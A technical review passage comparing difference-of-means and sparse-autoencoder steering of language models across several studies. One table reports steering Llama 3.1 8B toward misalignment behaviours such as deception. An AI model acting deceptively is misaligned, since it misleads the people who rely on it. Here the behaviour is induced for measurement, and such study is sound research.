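The features an SAE finds are learned estimates too, and they depend partly on chance. This matters because the argument for sparse features often depends on the assumption that an SAE recovers the directions the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% were for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

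Even this may overstate the agreement, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. The features that were active least often were the least likely to be shared, although many unshared features were not rare. This is a problem for the view, which holds that rare concepts are the ones that need a dictionary. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, and a rare concept may appear only in a large one.

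Supporters can reasonably reply that the disagreement between runs depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose themselves found more agreement with an older design. Using a looser measure, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the features in a small GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in a second run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features mostly have weak effects and respond to uncommon surface details. Together, these unstable features tend to cover the same small subspaces in every run, so the runs may represent the same information with different axes.

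Steering also doesn't require a unique direction. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour were very different but worked about equally well, and the same may be true of SAE features. But if many directions work, it is harder to argue that a concept needs the particular one an SAE finds. Results from a single dictionary are also hard to interpret, because a concept that lacks a good feature in one run may have one in the next. Steering the same concepts with features from several runs would show how much the results depend on the run.

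A successful demonstration also does not show that a dense direction would have failed. Showing that the Golden Gate Bridge needs a sparse feature would require comparing that feature with a difference of means between texts about the bridge and texts about other San Francisco landmarks, with the layer and strength tuned equally carefully for both. Supporters can reply that SAEs find concepts nobody thought to label, such as errors in code. This helps with exploring a model, but it matters less once someone has named the concept they want to steer.

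## Direct comparisons of difference-of-means and sparse autoencoder steering

AxBench is the largest study to steer the same concepts with both a difference of means and an SAE feature, and the difference of means did better on average. According to two later papers, AxBench used badly chosen or badly labelled features, and both papers report much higher scores for SAE steering. But neither tested a difference of means on its own concepts, so they are better evidence of why SAE features fail than of which method is better.

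### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from descriptions of SAE features. The features come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lists them with short descriptions, which language models wrote after reading texts that activated each feature. For each of the four sites, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions, such as references to rental services, the syntax of C and C++, and biographical information about a person.

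For each description, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that incorporated the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The difference-of-means vector came from these two sets of responses. The SAE vector was the decoder direction of the feature that the description was drawn from.

The steered model then answered 10 everyday requests at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the combined score is the harmonic mean,

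3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any rating is zero. A reply rated 2, 1 and 1, for example, scores 1.2. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues picked the best strength on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
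| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

Non-zero scores range from 1 to 2, so an average also shows roughly what share of replies worked at all. By this standard, both kinds of steering mostly failed, with between 8% and 17% of replies getting a non-zero score using SAE features and between 12% and 24% using differences of means. With prompting, in which GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, the share was between 45% and 89%.

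ReFT-r1, which learns one vector per concept from the same 144 responses, helps explain why. The vector is trained both to make the model produce the responses that contain the concept and to distinguish them from those that don't. At test time, Wu and colleagues added it to the activations the same way they added the difference of means, and it scored more than twice as high. So for many of these concepts, a single dense direction worked at the layer they steered, but neither averaging nor the SAE had found it.

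The difference-of-means advantage over SAE features also shrank with depth, from 0.12–0.13 at the earlier layer of each model to 0.02–0.03 at the later one.

### How often each method won

Wu and colleagues also compared the methods concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. The difference of means won 58.7% of these pairings, averaged over the four sites in their table, although their text gives 61.6%. The SAE feature therefore did at least as well on 41% of concepts or more. Many of the ties must be cases in which both methods scored zero, so this percentage may make the methods look closer than they are.

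We can estimate how common zero scores were from another method in the benchmark, a trained vector that almost never worked. At layer 20 of the smaller model, it averaged 0.001. With five test replies per concept, it can have scored above zero on at most three of the 500 concepts. Yet its win rate against SAE features was 32%. A tie counts as half a win, so nearly all of that 32% must come from ties at zero, which means the SAE features scored zero on about 64% of the concepts.

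The labels sort each concept into text, code or mathematics, and at every site roughly two thirds are text, a quarter are code and under a tenth are mathematics. But the tables of steering scores do not break results down by genre, by how broad a concept is, or by whether it is a topic or a style. Those breakdowns would help explain why concepts differ.

### Handicaps on both sides

Starting from SAE features guarantees that every concept has a feature in the dictionary, but the feature's description can be wrong. If the description misses what the feature does, the SAE vector fails the test, while the difference of means is unaffected because it is computed from examples of the description itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract patterns, and that this accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor results.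 For the smaller model, they also had to steer the chat version with SAEs trained on the base version.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, choosing SAE features that detected their concepts better did not improve steering. They measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The SAE features averaged 0.695 and the differences of means 0.942. When the researchers used their labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the SAE average rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

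The difference of means was also at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o mini wrote the responses with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. Every mean difference therefore includes whatever distinguishes the two models' prose. All concepts also shared the same set of responses without the concept, of which 70% answered text requests, 15% code requests and 15% mathematics requests. For a code concept, all the responses with the concept are about code, so the vector contains a large component for code in general. More examples would not remove these confounds, but the covariance method discussed earlier, which filters out such components, did much better on AxBench.

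AxBench is good evidence that a quickly made difference of means beats a sparse autoencoder feature with a machine-written label, but much weaker evidence about how well either method can work when used carefully.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers have been picking the wrong features to steer with. Some features mainly respond to a pattern in the input, and others mainly push the model towards certain words. Describing a feature by the texts that activate it doesn't show which kind it is.

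To separate them, Arad and colleagues first pass a feature's decoder direction through the output layer, as in the logit lens, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature strongly. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, and compute

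*P* = (1 − *r*/*N*) × *p*

where *r* is that token's rank, *p* is its probability and *N* is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature raised minus *P* without.

The rank hardly matters in this formula. Probabilities sum to one, so a token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the bracketed term for such a token is at least 0.9996. In effect, the output score measures how probable the feature can make one of its own words. Computing it requires no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per feature.

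Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. A feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". A hair feature at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

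Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In samples of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between had low scores for both. Some features with high scores for both made the model produce words that usually accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

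Arad and colleagues then went back to AxBench's 9-billion-parameter model, removed features with low output scores, and averaged over the rest:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
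| Difference of means, as reported in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as an almost threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. Other changes in the experiment accounted for about 0.10 of the total rise of 0.36 at layer 20, and about 0.25 of the 0.33 at layer 31. They suggest that different test requests or instability in the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may be responsible.

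A more likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues average each of the three ratings over a concept's replies and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one fluent reply discusses only the concept and ignores the request, while another answers the request but ignores the concept. AxBench scores both replies zero. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the combined score is 1.2. The two papers' scores are therefore not on the same scale, and the difference of means in the last row of the table would probably have scored higher under Arad and colleagues' method.

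The filter also removes concepts from the test, which is not what the paper's title suggests. Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept too. The 0.546 is an average over the concepts whose features have strong effects on the output, and Arad and colleagues did not steer these concepts with a difference of means. If these concepts are easier to steer, the difference of means would also have scored higher on them.

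Even so, the result is some evidence against Billa's untested prediction that SAE features should help most with concepts that lack output alignment, because the SAE features that steer best are those that favour particular words in the output. However, the output score would miss a feature that changed a text's tone without favouring any fixed set of words.

### Relabelling features with human tags

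Jørgensen and Hansen consider the labels more at fault than the features. They replaced descriptions written by language models with posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature-tag pair, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored the predictions with a version of F1, which is high only if most of the posts the feature picks out have the tag and the feature picks out most of the posts with the tag. They calculated it as though every tag applied to one post in a thousand, so that scores for common and rare tags are comparable. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

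In results posted on several forums, clamping the chosen features in Gemma 2 9B gave an average AxBench score close to LoRA's. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights, scored about 0.6. In one example, the alcohol feature was clamped while the model explained how to say "good evening" in French. The reply gave "Bonsoir", then warned about excessive drinking, and scored 1.5.

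Several details make the improvement credible. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, yet it also worked at layer 17. When they steered with 100 random features and the original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so their general set-up does not explain the gain. Clamping does not explain it either, since it did worse than addition in AxBench. The judge may even have been too strict, because it gave a concept rating of zero when the feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

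Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept and method in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen understand AxBench to have used one strength for all features, so they also think it mattered that they tuned the strength for each one. A smaller difference remains, because Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on 15 requests instead of five, which should make their choices more reliable.

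The larger problem is that Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts. AxBench drew descriptions at random from the dictionary's features. Jørgensen and Hansen searched thousands of features and many tags for the pairs that fit together best, so their test contains only concepts for which the dictionary has an unusually good feature. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, and it still scored higher than the SAE features overall. Prompting doesn't use the SAE, so at least some of the improvement must come from concepts that are easier to express or for the judge to recognise.

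This can't be the full explanation, because the gap in concept rating between prompting and SAE features was wide for the random features but mostly closed for the selected ones. The new labels seem to describe what the features produce. But the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so the procedure found better features as well as better labels. The output score contributed only modestly.

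AxBench also tried to choose features from examples. It fixed the concept and looked for the feature that detected it best, which brought no gain. Jørgensen and Hansen let the concept vary as well, and the gain was large. This suggests that SAEs can steer some concepts well but not others, and that most of the benefit comes from sticking to the concepts they steer well. But the two searches also judged features differently. AxBench used a feature's strongest activation anywhere in a text, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen required activity on a good share of the tokens, which favours features for the topic of a whole passage over features for single words.

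Their results also come from one family of models, since they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it. Every tag that passed their threshold had at least 50 posts, enough to compute a difference of means, but they did not compute one. Without that comparison, their paper shows that SAE features can steer well, but not that these features can steer anything a dense direction can't.

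### A comparison task by task

A smaller study, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), does steer each task with both methods. Xie computed the difference-of-means direction by averaging the differences in activation between prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase letters. To find an SAE feature, Xie listed the most active features at the last token of each prompt and kept those listed only when the instruction was present. Xie then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 31 and tested whether it would follow the instruction without seeing it.

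| Task | Difference of means | Best SAE feature | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% | not given |
| All lowercase | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| All uppercase | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |
| Ten languages | about equal | about equal | not given |
| Including a given word | some success in earlier work | no suitable feature | not given |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 82 to 90 prompts. If the sets were that size, the difference for lowercase is only three prompts, but the differences for JSON and uppercase are too large to be chance. The SAE scores are also helped by selection among features. For JSON, Xie tried three features that Neuronpedia describes as related to JSON, and the other two reached 25.6% and 0%.

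For instructions to include a given word, the same features ranked highest with and without the instruction, so there was no feature to steer with. We should expect this when the requested word changes every time. "Include the word *harbour*" and "include the word *violin*" share an operation, but there is no fixed concept for a feature to represent.

These results don't support the idea that narrow concepts need sparse features. Uppercase and lowercase are about equally narrow, yet the SAE feature worked clearly better than the difference of means on one and slightly worse on the other. The difference of means worked much better on JSON, which is at least as narrow as either.

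Xie also steered the base versions of both Gemma models towards step-by-step reasoning on four sets of arithmetic word problems. Constant steering with an SAE feature made the smaller model repeat "Since", so Xie started with a high strength and reduced it to almost nothing over the first eight or nine tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the right number appeared anywhere in the output. The columns for words give the results when Xie appended a single word to the prompt instead of steering.

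| Model and problem set | No steering | Difference of means | "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | SAE feature | "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.2 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.4 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
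| 9B, ASDiv | 73.1 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

The SAE feature outperformed the difference of means in seven of the eight comparisons, and Xie concludes that single features capture reasoning better than averages do. But the columns for words show that every steering result is within about three and a half points of the result for appending a single word. The difference of means reliably made the smaller model begin with "If" and the larger one with "First", and the SAE features did almost exactly as well as appending "Since" and "to". This suggests that the experiment mostly compares opening words, and that "Since" works better than "If" at the start of an arithmetic answer. The results are therefore weak evidence that either vector isolates a concept of reasoning.

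### Labels that do not name the effect

Several of the features that worked for Xie had labels unrelated to the task. The ones for lowercase text seem to concern audio and punctuation, and the one that produced uppercase text responds to rules and conditions in user agreements. A researcher who searched the dictionary for "uppercase" would not have found that feature, and a benchmark that tested it against its label would have recorded a failure.

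Even a label that fits at one strength can be wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on passages where the model disclaims having feelings or experiences. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of replies to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at about a third of the length of a typical activation replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although the label suggests they should have become more common. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared completely.

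Most of the philosophical replies were not fully coherent, so this case alone would not be convincing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a clearer case in Gemma 2 2B, where steering against a similar feature made the model write fluently as a collective "we". Neither case shows that such switches are common. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent example, though the text had usually begun to break down by the time steering was strong enough to change the style.

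They also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, are unreliable. These checks missed some replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Studies that rely on them may therefore count damaged text as successful steering, with either method.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether a feature has a consistent effect. They removed a feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how every possible next token's score changed each time. If the feature acts as a steering direction for the output, these changes should point the same way.

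Of the 10,632 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that were involved in recalling which country a city is in and had enough data to judge, only 25 had effects that shared a single direction. Between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within some simpler pattern, usually one with several dimensions. The rest showed no clear structure. Of the 239 features that support operations such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, only 3 had effects that shared a single direction, and nearly all the others were diffuse or impossible to classify.

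Hoang and colleagues explain the second result by what these features do. A feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has the same role in both but has to raise the score of a different word. The failure of SAE steering on Xie's word-inclusion task fits this explanation well. It also suggests that the difficulty lies in the concept, since a difference of means is also a fixed vector and later layers would treat it the same way.

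But the test is stricter than steering requires. A vector that makes a model write in German must make different words more likely at each step, so it would probably fail. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their normal strength, while steering usually raises them far above it, where the vector influences the output more and the context influences it less. They did not run the test on differences of means either, so low consistency may be a property of steering vectors in general. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, for example, differences of means moved about a third of answers the wrong way.

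### Crossing the type of concept with the method

None of these studies sorts concepts by type and steers every type with both methods under equal tuning. That comparison is needed to tell whether some concepts require sparse features. Xie's study comes closest, but it covers only formats, languages and arithmetic, not topics, tones or personas, and it uses one difference of means for each task.

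The concept-by-concept scores behind AxBench could provide a first test of whether the two methods fail on the same concepts. At layer 20 of the smaller model, SAE features scored zero on about 64% of concepts, and the difference of means won 55.2% of pairings. If the two methods won equally often where both had some success, the difference of means must have scored zero on about 54% of concepts. If the failures were unrelated, both methods would fail on about 35% of concepts, and the SAE feature alone would succeed on about 19%. If success depended only on the concept, the failures would overlap almost completely, and hardly any concepts would respond to the SAE feature alone.

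Five test replies per concept are too few to settle this, because a method that works on a fifth of replies would still fail on all five about a third of the time. The concepts that only the SAE feature steered would need a second test with new requests, a better-balanced difference of means and a human check of the label. If the SAE features still had the advantage and these concepts were mostly narrow, that would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis.

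## Whether broad concepts are easier to steer than narrow ones

If companions are what spoil a difference of means, dense directions should work well for broad concepts and badly for narrow ones. If they steer narrow concepts just as well, sparse features have less left to explain. The evidence is hard to compare, though, because researchers mean at least three things by breadth:

- **Abstraction** is how far a concept lies from the surface of the text. "Many exclamation marks" is concrete, and "the persona of a teacher" is abstract.
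- **Range of contexts** is how varied the situations are in which a concept can appear. The question for steering is whether the model represents it the same way in all of them.
- **Number of sub-topics** is how much a concept contains. "The media" covers books, newspapers and academic papers, while the Golden Gate Bridge is one landmark.

A concept can be broad because it is abstract, because it comes up in many contexts, or because it covers many sub-topics. It can also be broad in one of these senses and narrow in another. Exclamation marks, for example, are concrete but can appear in any reply. Most of the steering data are about abstraction and some are about contexts, but none of the studies below counts sub-topics.

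### Format, behaviour and persona

The largest test of how abstraction affects steering is ASTEER, a collection of 1.4 million steered replies that Fan and colleagues built from 150 concepts and 50 everyday prompts. They sorted the concepts into three levels of 50. The low level covers surface format, such as emojis or upper case, the middle level covers discourse behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and the high level covers persona, topic and overall framing. They excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered reply already showed the concept.

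The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently, for differences of means and for probes.

| Model | Vector | Format | Behaviour | Persona and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| | Probe | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| | Probe | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 9 | 21 | 20 |
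| | Probe | 10 | 25 | 22 |

Format did worst in every row, by a factor of about two. Fan and colleagues conclude that linear steering vectors capture surface attributes less effectively than more abstract concepts. But success doesn't keep rising with abstraction, since behaviour did at least as well as persona and topic in every row.

These percentages pool all the strengths tried (45 for the difference of means), so they partly measure how wide the range of useful strengths is. If steering a concept works on every prompt at nine of the 45 strengths, its success rate is 20%, even though a researcher who tuned the strength would succeed every time. Fan and colleagues found that the width of this range varies a lot between concepts, and that for some, a small increase in strength takes the output from no visible effect to ruined text.

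The concepts themselves may also explain the poor results on format. Of the 50 low-level concepts, 13 require either an exact count, such as "exactly 2 sentences", or something at the very beginning or end of the reply, such as a closing sentence that starts with "In conclusion". Only a few mid-level concepts and no high-level ones have such requirements. Fan and colleagues added the same vector at every step of generation, so it pushed towards "In conclusion" just as hard at the second word as in the last sentence. The push could not depend on how many sentences had been written or how close the reply was to its end. By contrast, 13 of the high-level concepts only require the reply to mention a subject, such as music or history, once anywhere.

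Formats that apply to every word can be easy to steer. In Xie's experiments, a difference-of-means direction produced lower-case text on 96% of prompts and JSON on 98%. Both formats are as concrete as anything in ASTEER's low level, so other formats may be hard to steer because of their timing rather than their concreteness.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a benchmark that keeps the underlying concept the same but specifies it at three levels of detail. In its worked example, steering towards the general concept was easy and usually left the rest of the reply intact. Steering towards a particular manner of expression made the model follow instructions less well. For the most detailed requirement, the concept score often stayed low even when the experimenters steered hard enough to damage the text. This is good evidence that precise demands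 are hard to meet by steering, but a demand can be very loose even when the concept is narrow, as in "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

ASTEER provides little evidence about narrow subjects because Fan and colleagues avoided them. They rejected AxBench's concepts as too specific to suit a wide range of prompts, giving "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. They also didn't test SAE features, so ASTEER can't show whether a sparse feature would do better on the concepts where both dense vectors failed.

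### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak also arranged their 50 behaviours from least abstract (style and format) to most abstract (public figures). Their results rise and then fall along this scale. The table gives the average trait score, rated out of 100 by GPT-4.1, when they steered Llama 3.1 8B and when they prompted it for the same behaviour.

| Category | Place on their scale | Steering | Prompting |
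|---|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | Low to medium | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | Medium to high | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | High | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | Highest | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think the important difference is between dispositions and knowledge. A trait such as neuroticism changes how the model says things, and they suggest the model stores it as a dense direction, which is easy to steer along with a vector. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts, such as her discovery of radium, which they describe as sparse knowledge that a vector doesn't retrieve. Their explanation is close to the hypothesis that some concepts need sparse features, but they did not steer with sparse features.

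Prompting scored 89.1 on public figures, so a lack of facts in Llama does not explain the low steering score. A name in the prompt passes through all 32 layers, and every later token can refer back to it. Bas and Novak added their vectors only at layer 15, which misses the first half of the network. The model may look up facts about a person in those early layers, in which case the low score comes from the choice of layer rather than the kind of concept. They expect that trying other layers might help. Golden Gate Claude is also evidence against the view that steering cannot bring in knowledge, because clamping one feature made a larger model talk at length about the Golden Gate Bridge.

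The high scores may also be misleading. They don't measure the change that steering produced, so they may be too high for agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, three of the five standard personality dimensions, which a chat assistant tends to show without steering. The trait score also doesn't measure damage to the reply. Across all behaviours, steering lowered the average relevance score to 44.0 and the average coherence score to 49.3, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. This damage could inflate the hallucination score, which was over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, because a judge may well see hallucination in a reply that no longer makes sense.

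The paper is also inconsistent about which categories steer best. In the section on steering strength, Bas and Novak write that persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Yet in the table, personality traits have the highest average, 90.8, and archetypes average only 67.1. If the averages come from the best strength for each behaviour, the table contradicts the text. If they cover all strengths, personality traits must have peaked at 90.8 or above, and archetypes higher still. Archetype scores would then have had to fall far below their peak while personality trait scores hardly fell, which also contradicts the text. Until someone resolves this, the gap for public figures is the safest result, because that category ranks last in both the text and the table.

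Studies also disagree about personas. Steering towards "doctor" scored 40 to 60 points below prompting in Bas and Novak's study, but Fan and colleagues put "the persona of a doctor" in one of their two more successful groups. They described the persona as careful, qualified and safety-aware, which is closer to a disposition than to a profession. A label like "persona" is apparently too coarse to predict much about how well steering will work.

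### How granularity is measured

Robertson and colleagues measured breadth in the second sense, by testing whether a concept's direction stays the same across contexts. They chose 20 concepts, ranging from "humorous" to "Golden Gate-centric", and had GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing instructions for each, one asking for the concept and one against it. GPT-5 also wrote 100 questions. The model under study answered every question under every instruction, which gave 5 × 100 = 500 activation differences per concept at each layer.

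This design separates two reasons why the differences might disagree. If two pairs of instructions give different directions for the same question, the wording of the instructions is responsible. If the instructions agree on each question but the direction changes between questions, the concept itself depends on context. Robertson and colleagues define

granularity = *γ* / *A*

where *γ* is the average cosine between differences that share a question, and *A* is the average cosine between all pairs of differences. They compute this at each layer and average the results. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, only 1,000 share a question, so *A* is almost entirely a measure of agreement between questions.

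Suppose differences for the same question have an average cosine of 0.6. If those for different questions also average 0.6, the granularity is 1, and one direction serves all questions equally well. If they average 0.5, the granularity is about 1.2. The actual values ranged from 0.73 for "hallucinating" on Gemma 3 27B to 1.30 for "numerical" (the habit of inserting numbers and dates) on Gemma 2 2B.

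A value below 1 means, surprisingly, that differences agree less when they share a question. This can happen because a fifth of the pairs from different questions share the same instructions, while pairs from the same question never do. If the differences depend heavily on the instructions and hardly at all on the question, those shared instructions raise *A* above *γ*. "Hallucinating" fits this description, since Robertson and colleagues found that some of its instruction pairs pointed in clearly different directions from the rest. Low granularity can therefore result from inconsistent instructions, not only from a stable concept.

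Across 20 concepts and three models, higher granularity was correlated with a slower search for good settings (*r* = 0.44) and a lower best result (*r* = −0.46). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The correlation with best result also appears within each model, so it probably doesn't come only from differences between models, though Gemma 3 27B had the lowest average granularity and the best results. Computed from the published tables, the within-model rank correlations are −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. Each is uncertain because there are only 20 concepts per model, but all three are negative.

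### A missing direction or an expensive search

These results bear on Robertson and colleagues' argument that a useful single direction usually exists and the difficulty is finding it. In their best settings for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the steering layer was between 14 and 19 for 15 of the 20 concepts. Using one fixed layer in this range would have suited most concepts, but not "professional", which did best at layer 2, or the Golden Gate Bridge, references to Google, references to charts, and hedging, which did best at layer 24 or 25. These last four have characteristic words, so steering close to the output may have worked by directly raising the probability of those words.

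The choice of layers and tokens also matters when researchers compute the vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used to compute the vector.

The Golden Gate Bridge is the standard example of a concept steered with a sparse feature, but Robertson and colleagues steered it with dense directions. They scored each setting from 0 to 100 by averaging a rating for the concept and a rating for coherence. The bridge's best steering score on Gemma 3 27B was 81.9, compared with 90.2 for the best of five written prompts. An ordinary difference of means scored about 6.5 points lower than their best vector, because a few activation differences were roughly ten times as long as the rest and dominated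 the average. Scaling every difference to length one before averaging solved this. On Gemma 2 2B, restricting the search to the layers that looked most promising lowered the score by 9 points, because the layers that worked were elsewhere.

A dense direction can make at least one model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations, and some of the apparent difficulty came from errors that are easy to correct. But the bridge was still among the four hardest concepts on every model, with best scores of 66.1 on Llama 3.3 70B and 61.4 on Gemma 2 2B. These scores are worse than they sound because a fluent reply that never mentions the concept already scores about 50, the average of about 0 for the concept and 100 for coherence. "Evil" was therefore barely steerable on Gemma 2 2B, where its best score after an extensive search was 55.3.

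An appendix to the same paper also weakens the strong form of the argument. Robertson and colleagues found that, on average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Concepts that depended heavily on the question in one model tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. Robertson and colleagues conclude that no way of constructing a single vector can remove this limit.

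They tried to get around it for eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Giving less weight to inconsistent instructions changed the vector so little that the score rose by only 0.1 points. Leaving out the most inconsistent instructions lowered the score by 0.7 points. Steering along the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8 points, because that direction was nearly at right angles to the concept.

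The appendix and the main argument are compatible if "useful" means clearly better than nothing. A single direction that is useful in this sense usually exists, but for granular concepts it is a compromise between contexts, and searching over layers and strengths will not make it fit all of them well. A single SAE feature would have the same limitation because its direction is also fixed.

### Subjects compared with manners

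Robertson and colleagues say that granularity roughly follows abstraction, with specific concepts being granular and hard to steer and abstract ones being stable and easy. Their own results allow a rough test. Ten of the 20 concepts are subjects that the model should bring up whatever the question: cryptography, cooking, darkness, economics, the Golden Gate Bridge, Google, charts, the sea, the media and numbers. The other ten are manners or dispositions, such as hedging, humour, sycophancy and apathy. Averaging the published figures for each group gives:

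| Model | Granularity, subjects | Granularity, manners | Best score, subjects | Best score, manners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.06 | 1.01 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.89 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.11 | 1.06 | 78.3 | 77.8 |

Subjects are slightly more granular on every model, which fits the first half of the claim. But they are about as easy to steer as the other group on two models, and easier on the third.

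Part of the reason is that some manners score badly whether they are produced by steering or by prompting. Apathetic replies tend to get low coherence ratings, and written prompts for apathy averaged 63.7 on Gemma 3 27B. Comparing each concept with its own best prompt removes most of this effect. On that model, steering scored an average of 2.7 points below the best prompt for subjects and 1.5 points below for manners, which is a small difference with ten concepts in each group.

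When Robertson and colleagues searched over layers and strengths, dense directions steered broad dispositions and particular subjects about equally well. This counts against the view that a difference of means suits broad dispositions but not particular subjects. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer, which could explain much of the gap they found between traits and public figures, although imitating a person is also harder than mentioning a subject.

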